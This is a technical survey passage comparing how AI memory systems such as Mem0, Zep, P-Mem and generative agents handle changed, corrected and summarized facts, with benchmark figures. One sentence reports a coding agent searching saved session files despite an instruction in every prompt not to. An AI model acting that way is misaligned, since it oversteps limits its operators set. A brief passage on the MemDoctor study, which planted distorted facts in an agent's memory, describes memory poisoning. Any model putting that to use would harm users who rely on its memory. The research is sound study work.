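Suppose Mem0's new algorithm starts with the same four entries: the Tokyo address, the cycling habit, the penicillin allergy and the summary "a Tokyo cycling commuter". After the three messages, the store contains all four plus three more: "moved to Osaka in May", "broke a leg in June" and "the user's brother is the one allergic to penicillin; the user misspoke".

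This store is missing no information, unlike the one the 2025 algorithm would have left. An assistant that read all seven entries could answer almost any question about the user correctly. But if the user asks for the best way to get to the office, a search may well return the cycling habit and the summary but not the broken leg.

| Question | Mem0's add-only algorithm |
|---|---|
| Does it find the old entry? | It may retrieve the Tokyo address while writing the new one, but it can only link the two. The broken leg is unlikely to bring up the cycling habit |
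| Does it judge the kind of conflict? | No. The true old address and the false allergy both stay as ordinary entries |
| Does it produce one current value? | No. The answer can be Osaka for one question and Tokyo for another, depending on the search |
| Does it revise derived entries? | No. "A Tokyo cycling commuter" stays as it was |
| Can someone undo the change? | Yes. Every old entry is intact, so removing a mistaken new one is enough |

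By itself, then, this algorithm doesn't reconcile contradictions. Keeping the old address does little harm, since it is worth having as history, but the allergy entry was never true. It would be more dangerous if the user had first denied having an allergy and later corrected that, because an assistant could still find the denial in the store.

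## Marking old entries as superseded without erasing them

A memory system can also keep an old entry and mark it as replaced. When a user moves to Osaka, "lives in Tokyo" stays in the store with an end date or a pointer to the new entry. The system still has to find the Tokyo entry and recognize the conflict, but a wrong decision no longer destroys the only copy of a fact.

### Zep's two timelines

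Zep is a commercial memory service built on Graphiti, open-source software that stores facts as edges in a graph. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe four timestamps on each edge. Two record when the fact was true, and two record when the system knew about it:

| Timestamp | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `valid_at` | When the fact became true |
| `invalid_at` | When the fact stopped being true |
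| `created_at` | When the system stored the fact |
| `expired_at` | When the system marked the fact as no longer valid |

Suppose the user writes "I moved to Osaka two weeks ago". Zep goes through these steps:

1. It saves the original message and the time the user sent it.
2. A model picks out the people, places and things in the message, and Zep matches them to nodes already in the graph.
3. A model writes the new fact as an edge between the user and Osaka. Zep checks for duplicates only among edges that connect the same two nodes, so the Tokyo edge doesn't come up yet.
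4. A model works out when the fact began, in this case by subtracting two weeks from the date of the message.
5. A model compares the new edge with existing edges that have a similar meaning. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, Zep sets the old edge's `invalid_at` to the new edge's `valid_at`.

Graphiti keeps the old edge in the graph, linked to the message it came from. According to an account of a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, it also records which messages caused it to invalidate an edge, so a reviewer can check whether those messages justified the change. Cognee, another memory product, gives an outdated node an end date instead of deleting it.

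Step 5 relies on a search for similar meanings, so it will often miss conflicts like the one between a broken leg and a cycling commute. This may partly explain why Zep scored only 6% on STALE.

### Dating a move and a mistake

Suppose the user said on January 10 that they live in Tokyo and are allergic to penicillin. On May 20 they say they moved to Osaka two weeks ago, and on June 15 they say "the allergy is my brother's, I misspoke". If Zep notices both conflicts, its rules produce these dates:

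| Fact | `valid_at` | `invalid_at` | `created_at` | `expired_at` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Tokyo | January 10 | May 6 | January 10 | May 20 |
| Lives in Osaka | May 6 | | May 20 | |
| Allergic to penicillin | January 10 | June 15 | January 10 | June 15 |
| Not allergic to penicillin | June 15 | | June 15 | |

To find what was true at time t, the software looks for facts where

valid_at ≤ t and (invalid_at > t or invalid_at is blank)

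To find what the system treated as true at time s, it can use the other two timestamps:

created_at ≤ s and (expired_at > s or expired_at is blank)

"Where did the user live in February?" is a question about the world, so the first rule applies and returns Tokyo. "What did the system have recorded as true in February?" needs the second rule, which returns the Tokyo address and the penicillin allergy. That answer is right even though the allergy was false, and it would explain why an assistant wrote a note about penicillin for the user's dentist that month. The two rules return different addresses for May 10 because the user was already in Osaka, but the system didn't record the move until May 20.

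However, if someone asks whether the user was allergic to penicillin in February, the answer under the first rule is yes. Zep has recorded the allergy as ending on June 15, as if the user had recovered that day.

A change should end the old fact on the day of the change, but a correction should end it on the day it supposedly began, leaving no period when it was true. The allergy's `invalid_at` should therefore be January 10, the same as its `valid_at`, while its `expired_at` stays June 15. The first rule would then never return the allergy, and the second would still show that the system treated it as true from January to June.

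Zep's rule would get this right only if the model dated "not allergic to penicillin" to January 10 or earlier. But Zep prompts the model to date present-tense statements to the time of the message, here June 15.

The same instruction makes some start dates misleading. The user may have lived in Tokyo for ten years before mentioning it on January 10, but a search for where they lived last December would find nothing.

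### Wrong dates and late arrivals

Zep's *Beyond Static Graphs* gives an example in which John says he bought an iPhone in July, then corrects the month to August. Graphiti changes the purchase date on the existing edge. This gives the right answer to questions about when John bought the phone, but the edge no longer shows that the system first stored July. A conventional database with two timelines would close the July version and add one for August.

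Graphiti also rewrites the text of facts it invalidates. For example, it changes "Maria works as a junior manager" to say that she held that job until her promotion. This helps a model that ignores dates, but anyone who wants to know exactly what the system had recorded before the promotion has to go back to the original message.

Facts can also arrive out of order. In another of Zep's examples, Josh says that he divorced Jane last month, then mentions that he married her in 2005. A newest-wins rule would list them as married. Graphiti sorts the two facts by start date and marks the marriage as ended. Rasmussen and colleagues describe a different rule that always gives priority to newly recorded information, which could get this example wrong.

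Sorting by date would also help with the old CV that lists an address in Kyoto, as long as the developer supplies the right date. Graphiti's *Temporal Model* recommends using the date a document was written, not the date the system received it.

A model estimates most of the dates on Zep's facts. A wrong start date on a new fact can also make the old fact's end date wrong, because Zep uses the same date for both. Until an update in July 2026, described in Zep's *More accurate fact validity dates*, Zep sometimes gave plans a start date in the future and treated facts as invalid once a soft deadline had passed. Zep can also put a precise start date on something untrue, such as a user's joke about living at the office, and Zep's *Facts* warns that the dates don't establish that a fact is true.

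### Reading a store that contains closed facts

*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for ignoring time during retrieval. In the design Rasmussen and colleagues tested, the search ranks facts by meaning, wording and position in the graph. The closed Tokyo fact can therefore rank above the Osaka fact, although the model that answers sees the dates beside each. Printed dates helped a great deal in Murshed's test.

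According to Graphiti's documentation, searches return only current facts unless the developer asks for a past date. But Qin and Lu (2026) found in *Memory of Memory* that Graphiti's results often contained both current and superseded values, and that the small model reading them didn't always choose the current one.

Rasmussen and colleagues tested Zep on LongMemEval. With GPT-4o, Zep answered about 65 of the 78 questions on updated information correctly, compared with 61 when the model read the full history. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it answered about 58, compared with 60. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, though the researchers suggest that less capable models may have trouble understanding Zep's dates. Zep's main advantage was using about 1,600 tokens per question instead of 115,000.

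### Mem0's Dream

Mem0 has taken a simpler approach since it stopped overwriting memories. Its Dream feature labels each memory as active, superseded or merged, and links a replaced memory to the newer one.

| State | When Dream uses it | Default search | Search with `latest_only` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing has replaced the memory | Returned | Returned |
| Superseded | A newer memory replaces the same fact | Returned with a label | Left out |
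| Merged | A newer memory contains the same information and more | Left out | Left out |

Dream doesn't delete anything and takes no action in ambiguous cases. Developers can exempt individual memories and retrieve merged ones with a separate setting. Mem0 says superseding and merging run automatically on every plan.

Superseded memories appear by default because applications may need the history. They also take up places in the search results, which is one of the problems Mem0 created Dream to solve. Even when "Lives in Tokyo" is labeled as outdated, it can still push the current Osaka address out of the results.

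`latest_only` keeps the old Tokyo entry out of search results, but the assistant then can't answer a question about the user's old neighborhood. The setting also makes Dream's mistakes more serious. If Dream wrongly records a move to Nagoya, a search for current facts leaves out the true address in Osaka. An application could use `latest_only` for most questions and search the full history for questions about the past, but it would have to tell the two kinds of question apart before searching.

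Dream also has no separate label for a fact that was never true. After the user's correction, Dream would mark the penicillin allergy "superseded", like the Tokyo address, so a model reading the history could conclude that the user had outgrown it.

As Mem0's announcement describes it, Dream can mark an old memory as superseded during extraction, but only if that memory is already in the model's context. In the company's own example, the search misses the Tokyo address when the user moves to Osaka, so the Tokyo address would stay active.

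Only Dream's third operation, synthesis, runs in the background, and it writes summaries of recurring patterns without retiring the memories behind them. Dream does fix the easier case, in which the search retrieves the Tokyo address. Previously, Mem0's model could only add the Osaka address alongside it, but now it can also mark the Tokyo address as superseded.

In the walkthrough *Stale AI agent memory and how Mem0 Dream fixes it*, Mem0 tried Dream on about 27 entries from an imaginary athlete. Dream superseded four facts, including an old race goal and a knee injury that had since healed. This shows Dream can work, but the walkthrough doesn't report how many outdated facts it missed. A search would also find the right memory far more easily among 27 entries than among several hundred.

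### Retiring an entry before there is a replacement

In Zep and Dream, a new fact closes an old one. But sometimes new information shows that an entry is wrong without supplying the correct fact. For example, the user might say that they no longer live in Tokyo but not where they live now.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, designed a memory system for this situation. TEPA stores each entry under a key, such as a type of task, with a value, such as the tool that works for it. It counts how often later evidence supports the entry (s) and how often it contradicts it (f), then estimates the probability that the entry still holds:

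q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA revokes an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow to revoke an entry with a long record of success. After 10 supporting observations, for example, it would take 25 contradictions. TEPA therefore also revokes an entry if it has at least three recent outcomes and its recent success rate falls below 34%, so one success in three is low enough.

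Revoked entries go into an archive that ordinary searches skip. If an old tool starts working again, new evidence can reactivate its entry.

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on simulated tasks in which an agent had to choose the right tool. They ran 50 sequences of 160 tasks, divided into four phases. The correct tools stayed the same at first, changed slightly, reversed completely and finally changed back, but nobody told the agent when this happened. These were the success rates during the full reversal:

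| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Append-only memory | 21.0% |
| Last-write-wins memory | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clearing the memory after a failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

The append-only agent did worse than an agent with no memory because it kept retrieving tools that no longer worked. If a system retrieves an outdated entry with probability ξ and follows it with probability η, outdated entries cause errors on a share ξη of tasks. Memory does more harm than good if ξη is greater than the benefit from entries that are still correct.

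Last-write-wins replaces old entries, but it did no better than appending in this test because it saved only successful attempts. After the reversal, the agent kept trying the old tool and failing, so there was no new success to write and the old entry stayed in place. TEPA counted the failures as evidence against the entry and revoked it before the agent had found a tool that worked.

This result is weak evidence of how the methods compare when users state new facts outright. On short questions about explicitly updated facts, TEPA and last-write-wins both scored 89.0%, while appending scored 58.3%. The tool test also used no language model, and its fixed rules always assigned the correct key. When Zhou and colleagues gave TEPA a wrong key 20% of the time, its score during the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%.

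Avoiding outdated entries doesn't always make a memory useful. In a separate test where user preferences changed, a version of TEPA that checked new entries before using them succeeded on 91.0% of tasks, about the same as an agent with no memory.

### Separate labels for outdated and false values

Qin and Lu's P-Mem can distinguish a change from a correction. It keeps every value that a fact has had under one key and links each value to the one it replaced. When new information arrives, a model chooses one of six operations:

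| Operation | When the model should choose it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEPT | The fact has changed | The new value becomes current, and the old one is marked superseded |
| REJECT | The old value was wrong | The old value is marked contradicted |
| CONTEST | Two values conflict and nothing favors either | The old value stays current but is flagged, and the new one is kept as an alternative |
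| RESOLVE | New evidence settles an open conflict | One value becomes current, and the others are marked contradicted |
| REVOKE | Someone withdraws the current value | The previous value becomes current again, if there is one |
| NOOP | The fact is already known | The store adds the message as further support |

ACCEPT is the right choice for the move to Osaka, because it keeps Tokyo as history. REJECT with no new value is right for the allergy, because it marks the old claim as false and leaves the user with no recorded allergy. A later reader can tell the two cases apart without relying on dates.

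The links between values also let P-Mem undo an update. In one of Qin and Lu's examples, a client's budget rises from $30,000 to $50,000, but a week later the user says the increase was a mistake. P-Mem then follows the link from $50,000 back to $30,000.

Qin and Lu tested this with 140 cases in which someone reported that an object had moved, then withdrew the report without saying where the object had been. P-Mem restored the old location every time. A store of raw statements led to the right answer in 97.9% of cases when the withdrawal came immediately and 92.0% when 32 unrelated events came first. Graphiti kept the old location in every case but never answered correctly, because it had no operation for reopening a closed edge.

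Zep's *Clearing edge timestamps and replacing attributes* describes a June 2026 update that lets developers remove an edge's end date by hand. Someone still has to notice the mistaken date and find the right edge.

P-Mem also flagged every conflict in which two reports disagreed and nothing favored either one. After a later report settled the matter, 97.9% of its answers were correct. The raw store flagged 96.4% of the conflicts but answered only 57.1% of the later questions correctly.

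These tests don't show how well a model would choose among the six operations in real conversations. Nearly all the updates in Qin and Lu's larger benchmarks called for ACCEPT, and they tested the other five operations mainly in small, controlled cases. They also point out that marking an entry as revoked doesn't erase it. If a user asks for something to be deleted for privacy, the system has to remove the text, its embedding and anything derived from it.

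### Results on FactConsolidation

The FactConsolidation task in MemoryAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Wang and McAuley, tests whether a system can keep track of many replaced facts. The system reads a numbered list of invented facts, in which later facts replace earlier ones without being marked as replacements. Qin and Lu used lists of 455, 4,580 and 18,332 facts. In each list, 55% to 63% of the keys received a new value at least once.

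Each list comes with 100 single-hop questions, which require one current fact, and 100 multi-hop questions, which require combining several. A multi-hop question might ask for the country where someone's employer is based. The table shows results as percentages for the three lists, from shortest to longest. An answer is stale if it gives a fact's old value. Stale rates cover only single-hop questions.

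| Method | Single-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy | Stale answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Mem | 95 / 95 / 88 | 41 / 21 / 11 | 4.7 / 5.8 / 4.2 |
| Raw facts with position numbers | 94 / 94 / 90 | 14 / 10 / 8 | 6.3 / 5.8 / 5.6 |
| Raw facts | 71 / 72 / 86 | 17 / 12 / 9 | 37.5 / 30.4 / 11.3 |
| Mem0 1.0.1 | 36 / 45 / 30 | 5 / 4 / 2 | 43.8 / 46.4 / 59.2 |
| Graphiti | 15 / 32 / 12 | 1 / 1 / 4 | 18.8 / 10.1 / 15.5 |

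P-Mem did no better on single-hop questions than a raw store that recorded each fact's position in the list. The positions showed which fact came later, and that was usually enough for the model to answer correctly without the old facts being marked as superseded.

P-Mem's advantage was on multi-hop questions, where it scored 41% on the shortest list, compared with 14% for the numbered store. Qin and Lu attribute the gap to errors that compound when the model has to choose a current value at each step. That can't be the whole explanation, since two steps at 94% accuracy each would still give about 88%. Both methods retrieved 12 items per question, and many of the numbered store's items were probably old versions of facts. P-Mem had one current value per key, so its 12 items could cover more of the facts needed. Letting the model make further searches raised P-Mem's score to 53%.

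The version of Mem0 that Qin and Lu tested probably kept so many outdated values because it usually failed to overwrite them. In their test of withdrawn reports, it made the requested update in only 8.6% of cases. Its poor results are therefore probably not good evidence against overwriting, though Qin and Lu interpret them that way.

Graphiti's low scores are mostly due to Qwen3-4B, the small model that Qin and Lu used in every system. Qwen3-4B turned the 455 facts in the shortest list into only 110 edges. With a larger model building the graph, Graphiti's single-hop score rose from 15% to 77%, but adding each piece of text took 133 seconds instead of about 16.

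TEPA's results on the same benchmark also show the limits of revoking old entries. Its 89.0% came from single-hop questions on the shortest list. It scored 4% on multi-hop questions, compared with 8% for appending, and 0% on single-hop questions about the longest list, compared with 35%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the way the system selected facts for each question. P-Mem's 88% on the longest list suggests that keeping only current values doesn't have to cause this failure.

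### What numbered facts with clean keys leave untested

FactConsolidation's facts come from templates, so it is easy to tell when two are about the same attribute. Even so, P-Mem's small model initially created 346 keys for the shortest list, which has only 239. A second check that compared the names of similar keys cut the rate of stale answers from 9.4% to 4.7%.

Ordinary conversations are much harder. Qin and Lu tested P-Mem on LongMemEval's 78 questions about updated information. When it answered from its stored current values, it scored 52.6%, compared with 69.2% for a plain search of the original messages, and it gave more outdated answers. Users often mentioned updates in passing, and the small model missed them. In one case, an amount changed from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the model extracted neither figure.

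A larger model found more of the facts and raised accuracy to 61.5%, but nearly every fact still ended up under its own key, and a new value can't supersede an old one stored under a different key. When Qin and Lu merged keys more aggressively, the rate of stale answers fell from 20.4% to 13.0%, but the merging also combined some unrelated facts, and accuracy fell to 57.7%.

FactConsolidation also doesn't test whether a system keeps compatible facts. On LongMemEval, Qin and Lu removed retrieved messages that a later message seemed to replace. This cut the rate of stale answers on questions about updates from 23.6% to 10.9%, but it reduced accuracy across all 500 questions from 52.6% to 45.6%. The system sometimes discarded compatible facts. For example, counting the films a user has watched requires every film, but the system treated each new one as a replacement for the last.

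The newest fact in the list is always the right one, so a system never has to reject a newer entry because it is a joke, comes from an old CV or gives a friend's address. The task also excludes corrections to facts that were never true, and changes, such as a broken leg, that affect a different attribute.

The questions in FactConsolidation are also only about current values. A system that erased every old address could score as well as one that kept them all, so the test can't measure the main benefit of marking entries as superseded.

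## Reflections and summaries built on entries that later change

Correcting an entry doesn't update the reflections and summaries a system has already built from it. Even if a system marks m1 ("lives in Tokyo") as superseded as soon as the user mentions Osaka, the summary s1 ("a Tokyo cycling commuter") stays the same.

Systems write derived entries like s1 because raw records are long and often don't answer a question directly. Some add each new conclusion beside the old ones, and others keep rewriting a single summary.

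### How generative agents write reflections

In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) placed 25 characters in a simulated village called Smallville and had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, decide what each one did and said. Every character, or agent, has a memory stream, which is a list of plain-text entries, each stored with the times it was created and last retrieved. The stream holds everything the agent observes, along with its plans and its reflections, which are more general conclusions about itself and others.

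The stream soon outgrows the prompt, so the software scores the entries and retrieves the highest-ranked ones that fit:

score = recency + importance + relevance

- Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the entry.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives an entry when the software creates it. Cleaning a room gets a 2, and asking a crush on a date gets an 8.
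- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation.

The software rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

Reflections help with questions that no single observation answers. When asked which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, an agent named Klaus who has only observations picks Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor he passes often but barely knows. With reflections about his own love of research and Maria's, he picks Maria. The software produces reflections as follows:

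1. It adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the total exceeds 150. That takes 76 events rated 2, or 19 rated 8. In practice, agents reflected two or three times a day.
2. The model reads the 100 latest entries and proposes three questions, such as what Klaus is passionate about.
3. The software searches the stream for each question. The results can include earlier reflections.
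4. The model writes five insights and cites the entries behind each one. For example, it might cite entries 1, 2, 8 and 15 for the insight that Klaus is dedicated to his research.
5. The software adds the insights to the stream, with pointers to the cited entries.

Since reflections can cite other reflections, they form trees with observations at the bottom.

### Old reflections stay in the stream

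Nothing in this procedure edits or withdraws a reflection. If an agent had written s1 in January, it would have stored pointers to m1 and m2 ("cycles to work every day"). When the user moves, the software adds the news to the stream without changing s1. The agent may well write in its next reflection that the user is settling into Osaka, but the software then ranks the two reflections against each other in every search.

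The recency score can favor the wrong one because it depends on when the software last used an entry, not when it wrote the entry. An entry last retrieved 30 days ago has a recency of about 0.03 before rescaling, while s1 scores close to 1 if the assistant used it this morning. Each retrieval resets an entry's recency, so a frequently retrieved reflection keeps its advantage even when it is outdated.

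A stale reflection can also make later reflections wrong. If s1 turns up in step 3, the model may cite it as evidence for a new insight, such as that the user would enjoy a Tokyo cycling club. The new entry has today's date and a source that looks valid.

Other parts of the design do handle change. Each agent's map of the village goes out of date when the agent leaves an area, and the software updates it when the agent returns. When an agent reacts to something unexpected, the software rewrites the rest of its plan. Park and colleagues could have used the stored pointers to recheck reflections in a similar way, but the procedure they describe doesn't include this step.

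### What the Smallville test measured

To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed agents after two simulated days. They had 100 people watch replays of the agents' lives and rank five sets of answers by how believable they were. One set came from the full design, three came from versions that couldn't read some or all of the stream, and one came from crowdworkers playing the agents. They converted the rankings into ratings, on which a higher number means more wins:

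| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No access to the stream | 21.21 |

Reflections clearly made the agents' answers more believable, but not necessarily more consistent, since an agent can believably describe an outdated situation. The agents' conclusions also had only two days to go out of date.

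Complete inventions were rare, with six hallucinations in 453 answers about whether an agent knew another agent. Embellishments were a bigger problem. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko said that her neighbor, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*. If an agent makes such a claim in conversation, the listener can store it as an observation and later draw conclusions from it.

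Isabella's interests also drifted. Other agents suggested ideas for her Valentine's Day party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely said no. She later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training had made the agents too agreeable. So even an accurate record of what Isabella said would support a doubtful conclusion about what she likes.

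### Summaries that replace themselves

A rolling summary avoids competition between old and new conclusions by keeping only one version. The model writes each version S_t from the previous version and the latest messages x_t:

S_t = F(S_{t−1}, x_t)

This makes some conflicts easy to settle because the model sees the whole text without a search, as it does with Letta's blocks. When the user moves, the model can replace "a Tokyo cycling commuter" with "lives in Osaka". Few other designs reconsider their derived entries this often.

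The rejected value disappears, however, unless the model includes it in the new summary. If the summary drops Tokyo in May, the model can't recover it in June, because it no longer has the January messages. Even a careful rewrite can create a new error. "An Osaka cycling commuter" combines the new city with the old habit, although nobody has said how the user gets to work in Osaka.

Later versions inherit such errors. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for false claims that survive because the model copies them from one version of its memory to the next. When a claim fits the rest of the summary, the model has no evidence against it, because the original messages are no longer available.

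Rewriting also makes true entries vaguer. *MemTrace* (2026), an analysis of errors in memory systems, found this in Mem0's updates. In one case, Mem0 replaced an entry that the user had opened a car maintenance shop with one that the user had opened a shop, which was a dream and took hard work. The new entry is true, but Mem0 can't use it to answer what kind of shop it was.

A summary can keep the right answer but drop the details needed to correct it later. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) calls this "brittle memory". Suppose a summary records that a trip will cost $2,400 but leaves out the fares and hotel prices. If the user then says that one fare was wrong, the model can't recalculate the total. The paper reports that summary-like memories often drop such details, and that the same model may then say it doesn't know or confidently give a wrong value, depending on what the memory kept.

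### How much repeated summarizing loses

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) imitated how coding assistants shorten long conversations. The researchers generated ten software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens and wrote 1,146 questions about them. In each cycle, a model cut the current text to a sixth of its length, and the researchers appended about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. Then Qwen2.5-7B answered the original questions.

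It got 90.1% right with the full original conversation, 43.2% after one cycle, and 36.8% after three. With no information, it got 11.8%.

| Type of information | Full conversation | After three cycles |
|---|---|---|
| The user's general preferences | 91.1% | 62.0% |
| Lessons from mistakes | 93.0% | 36.3% |
| Facts about the project | 89.3% | 31.5% |

The lessons in the middle row matter most for contradictions because each one corrects an earlier mistake by the model, and losing the lesson allows that mistake to return. Preferences fared better partly because they are easier to guess, with 31.8% correct even without any context.

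The figures overstate how much information was lost through summarizing alone. A small model had to find each answer in a prompt that also contained 60,000 tokens of newer work, so it may have overlooked facts that were still in the summaries.

The test also rewards remembering a lesson even if it is false. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a lesson that `hmac.new()` doesn't exist in Python's standard library, when in fact it does. The system had recorded a false conclusion about a bug as a lesson, and a summary that dropped it would have lost a point.

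*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) compared summaries with an archive. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a document in chunks and then had to recall twelve facts from it. When the model periodically replaced its working memory with a summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts. When it instead kept every chunk and searched for the relevant one after receiving a question, it recalled about 95%. A model that summarizes has to choose which facts to keep before it knows the question.

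The loss is probably greater in small models, but larger agents can also lose facts this way. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tracked ten facts through 108 successive summaries of a coding agent's work. The first summary contained none of them. Midway through, one of the agent's searches happened to bring all ten back into its context. They appeared in the next two summaries but not in the third. Near the end, the agent recovered them by searching the software's saved session files, although every prompt included an instruction not to.

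### Rewriting lessons that were right to begin with

These tests measure forgetting. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that rewriting can also make a memory harmful. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory, then had it write general lessons from the correct solutions. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, but when it updated them after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round.

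The 100% baseline is inflated because the researchers chose puzzles that had already been solved. In a larger repeat that gives a fairer comparison, average accuracy over ten runs on 33 puzzles was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The selection can't explain the whole drop on the first 19 puzzles, because writing the lessons all at once did not lower accuracy.

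Zhang and colleagues then changed what the model could do during each update, while giving it the same puzzles in the same order:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

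Basing new lessons on flawed old ones seems to do more damage than editing lessons in place, though they call editing the most damaging single step. Forbidding edits gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20. Appending lessons instead of editing them doesn't solve this problem if the model can still see its earlier conclusions. A stale reflection can mislead a generative agent in the same way.

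Deleting lessons helped, so a memory system shouldn't keep every conclusion forever. The raw solutions did best because they contained details that the lessons left out. An assistant may still need to summarize, because a few worked solutions fit easily into a prompt but years of conversation don't.

The same problem occurred in newer models that managed their own memories and could freely check, revise and delete them. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without a memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its starting score. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%.

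These experiments show that derived entries can end up wrong even when every source stays true. They don't show how well models revise a lesson when its source turns out to be false, because no puzzle's solution changed during the experiments.

### A-MEM's revised notes

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) rewrites part of each memory and leaves the rest unchanged. It stores each memory as a note, an idea taken from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping linked notes on cards. Each note contains the original message, its time, an embedding and links to other notes. A model also writes keywords, tags and a one-sentence description of the context for each note.

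When a new note arrives, an embedding search finds the most similar existing ones. A model decides which of them to link to the new note and whether to revise their descriptions and tags. The revised notes then replace the old versions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that the released software makes both decisions in one model call.

Suppose a note contains the message "I live in Tokyo" and the description "a Tokyo cycling commuter". When the user mentions moving to Osaka, the model could change the description to "the user's home until May 2026" and leave the message intact. This is sensible because the description is the system's interpretation and the message is the evidence for it.

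However, the prompt contains an instruction to update descriptions according to the model's understanding of the notes, but nothing about contradictions. A model could follow it perfectly by adding "interested in Japanese cities" to both notes. A-MEM also relies on similarity search to find the old note, which may partly explain its low score on STALE.

Xu and colleagues found that revising notes helped on LoCoMo. With GPT-4o-mini, removing this step lowered the score from 45.9 to 31.2 on questions that combine several facts. The score measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer. Better descriptions probably made related notes easier to find and use. But LoCoMo doesn't test changed facts, so this result gives little evidence of whether A-MEM corrected any outdated notes.

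### Keeping a path back to the original messages

If a summary includes pointers to its sources, a system can check them before relying on it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the TierMem memory around this idea in *From Lossy to Verified*. They were worried that a summary might turn "severe peanut allergy" into "dietary preferences", so that an assistant couldn't tell whether a snack is safe.

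TierMem stores the full conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens that nothing can edit. Above these pages sits a searchable set of short summaries, each with links to the pages that support it. When a question arrives:

1. The software retrieves the most relevant summaries.
2. A small model called the router decides whether they contain enough detail to answer.
3. If they do, the system answers from them. If not, it reads the linked pages first and searches the other pages if it needs more.
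4. The system can then save what it found as a new summary or use it to update an existing one, again with links. Zhu and colleagues turned this step off for their main tests.

On LoCoMo, TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly, compared with 75.5% using summaries alone and 87.3% when it always read the pages. It used 54% fewer input tokens than always reading the pages, or 46% fewer counting the router's own input.

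The links helped a little. When the system searched all the pages without them, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.6%. On the questions that the router sent to the pages, it fell from 81.7% to 77.5%.

On LongMemEval's 78 questions about updated information, though, the router didn't help. TierMem got about 58 right, compared with 59 from summaries alone and 66 when it always read the pages. This is probably because the router checks for missing details, and an outdated summary doesn't seem to be missing anything. For example, "A Tokyo cycling commuter" appears to be enough for an assistant to suggest a weekend ride, even if it is outdated.

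Even if the router sent that question to the pages, the links would lead to the January conversation, which confirms that the user lives in Tokyo. The news about Osaka is on a later page that s1 never cited. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) makes the general point that a provenance link from a memory to its source stays correct after a newer record replaces that source. An agent therefore finds the correction only if it uses one of its limited checks to look for the current record.

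The original messages are still worth keeping because other evidence can limit the harm from a false memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted facts in an agent's memory and found that 80% remained at the end of the dialogue. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images supported the right answer.

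### Acting on the pointers when a source changes

To keep summaries up to date, a system has to follow the pointers in the other direction, from a replaced source to the entries that cite it, as Wang and colleagues do in PACMI. It can then stop using those entries or rewrite them from current sources. Generative agents already store the pointers needed for this.

A flag that only marks a source as no longer current isn't enough to determine whether the system should add a date to the summary, as with the move, or remove a false claim from it, as with the allergy.

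Following pointers from m1 fixes only s1's error about the city. To fix the error about cycling, a model first has to infer that the broken leg affects m2. Once the system suspends m2, the pointer from m2 leads to s1 without any further reasoning.

They also work only if the model cites the right sources. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined 400 entries that memory systems had written from conversations. Many entries seemed unsupported by the passages they cited, but a wider search of the earlier conversation found support for nearly 60% of them. Between 17% and 21% of all entries remained unsupported. These figures imply that the citations were inadequate for roughly half of all entries. If s1 cited only the message about cycling, the move to Osaka would never cause it to be flagged.

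Some of the unsupported entries combined true facts into a claim that nobody had made. In one of Liu and Zhao's examples, a user moves to Boston and has a new job, and the system writes that the user moved because of the job. "An Osaka cycling commuter" is the same sort of error, so a system that rewrites s1 should check the whole new sentence and not just its parts. The checkers Liu and Zhao tested accepted between 59% and 89% of unsupported entries, depending on the model.

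Software could record everything the model read while writing an entry instead of relying on the sources the model cites. *MemShift* (2026) warns that this record only approximates the entry's true dependencies. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests labeling each link as verified, likely or unknown. If a source no longer holds, a system could then retire the entries with a verified link to it and recheck those whose link is likely or unknown.

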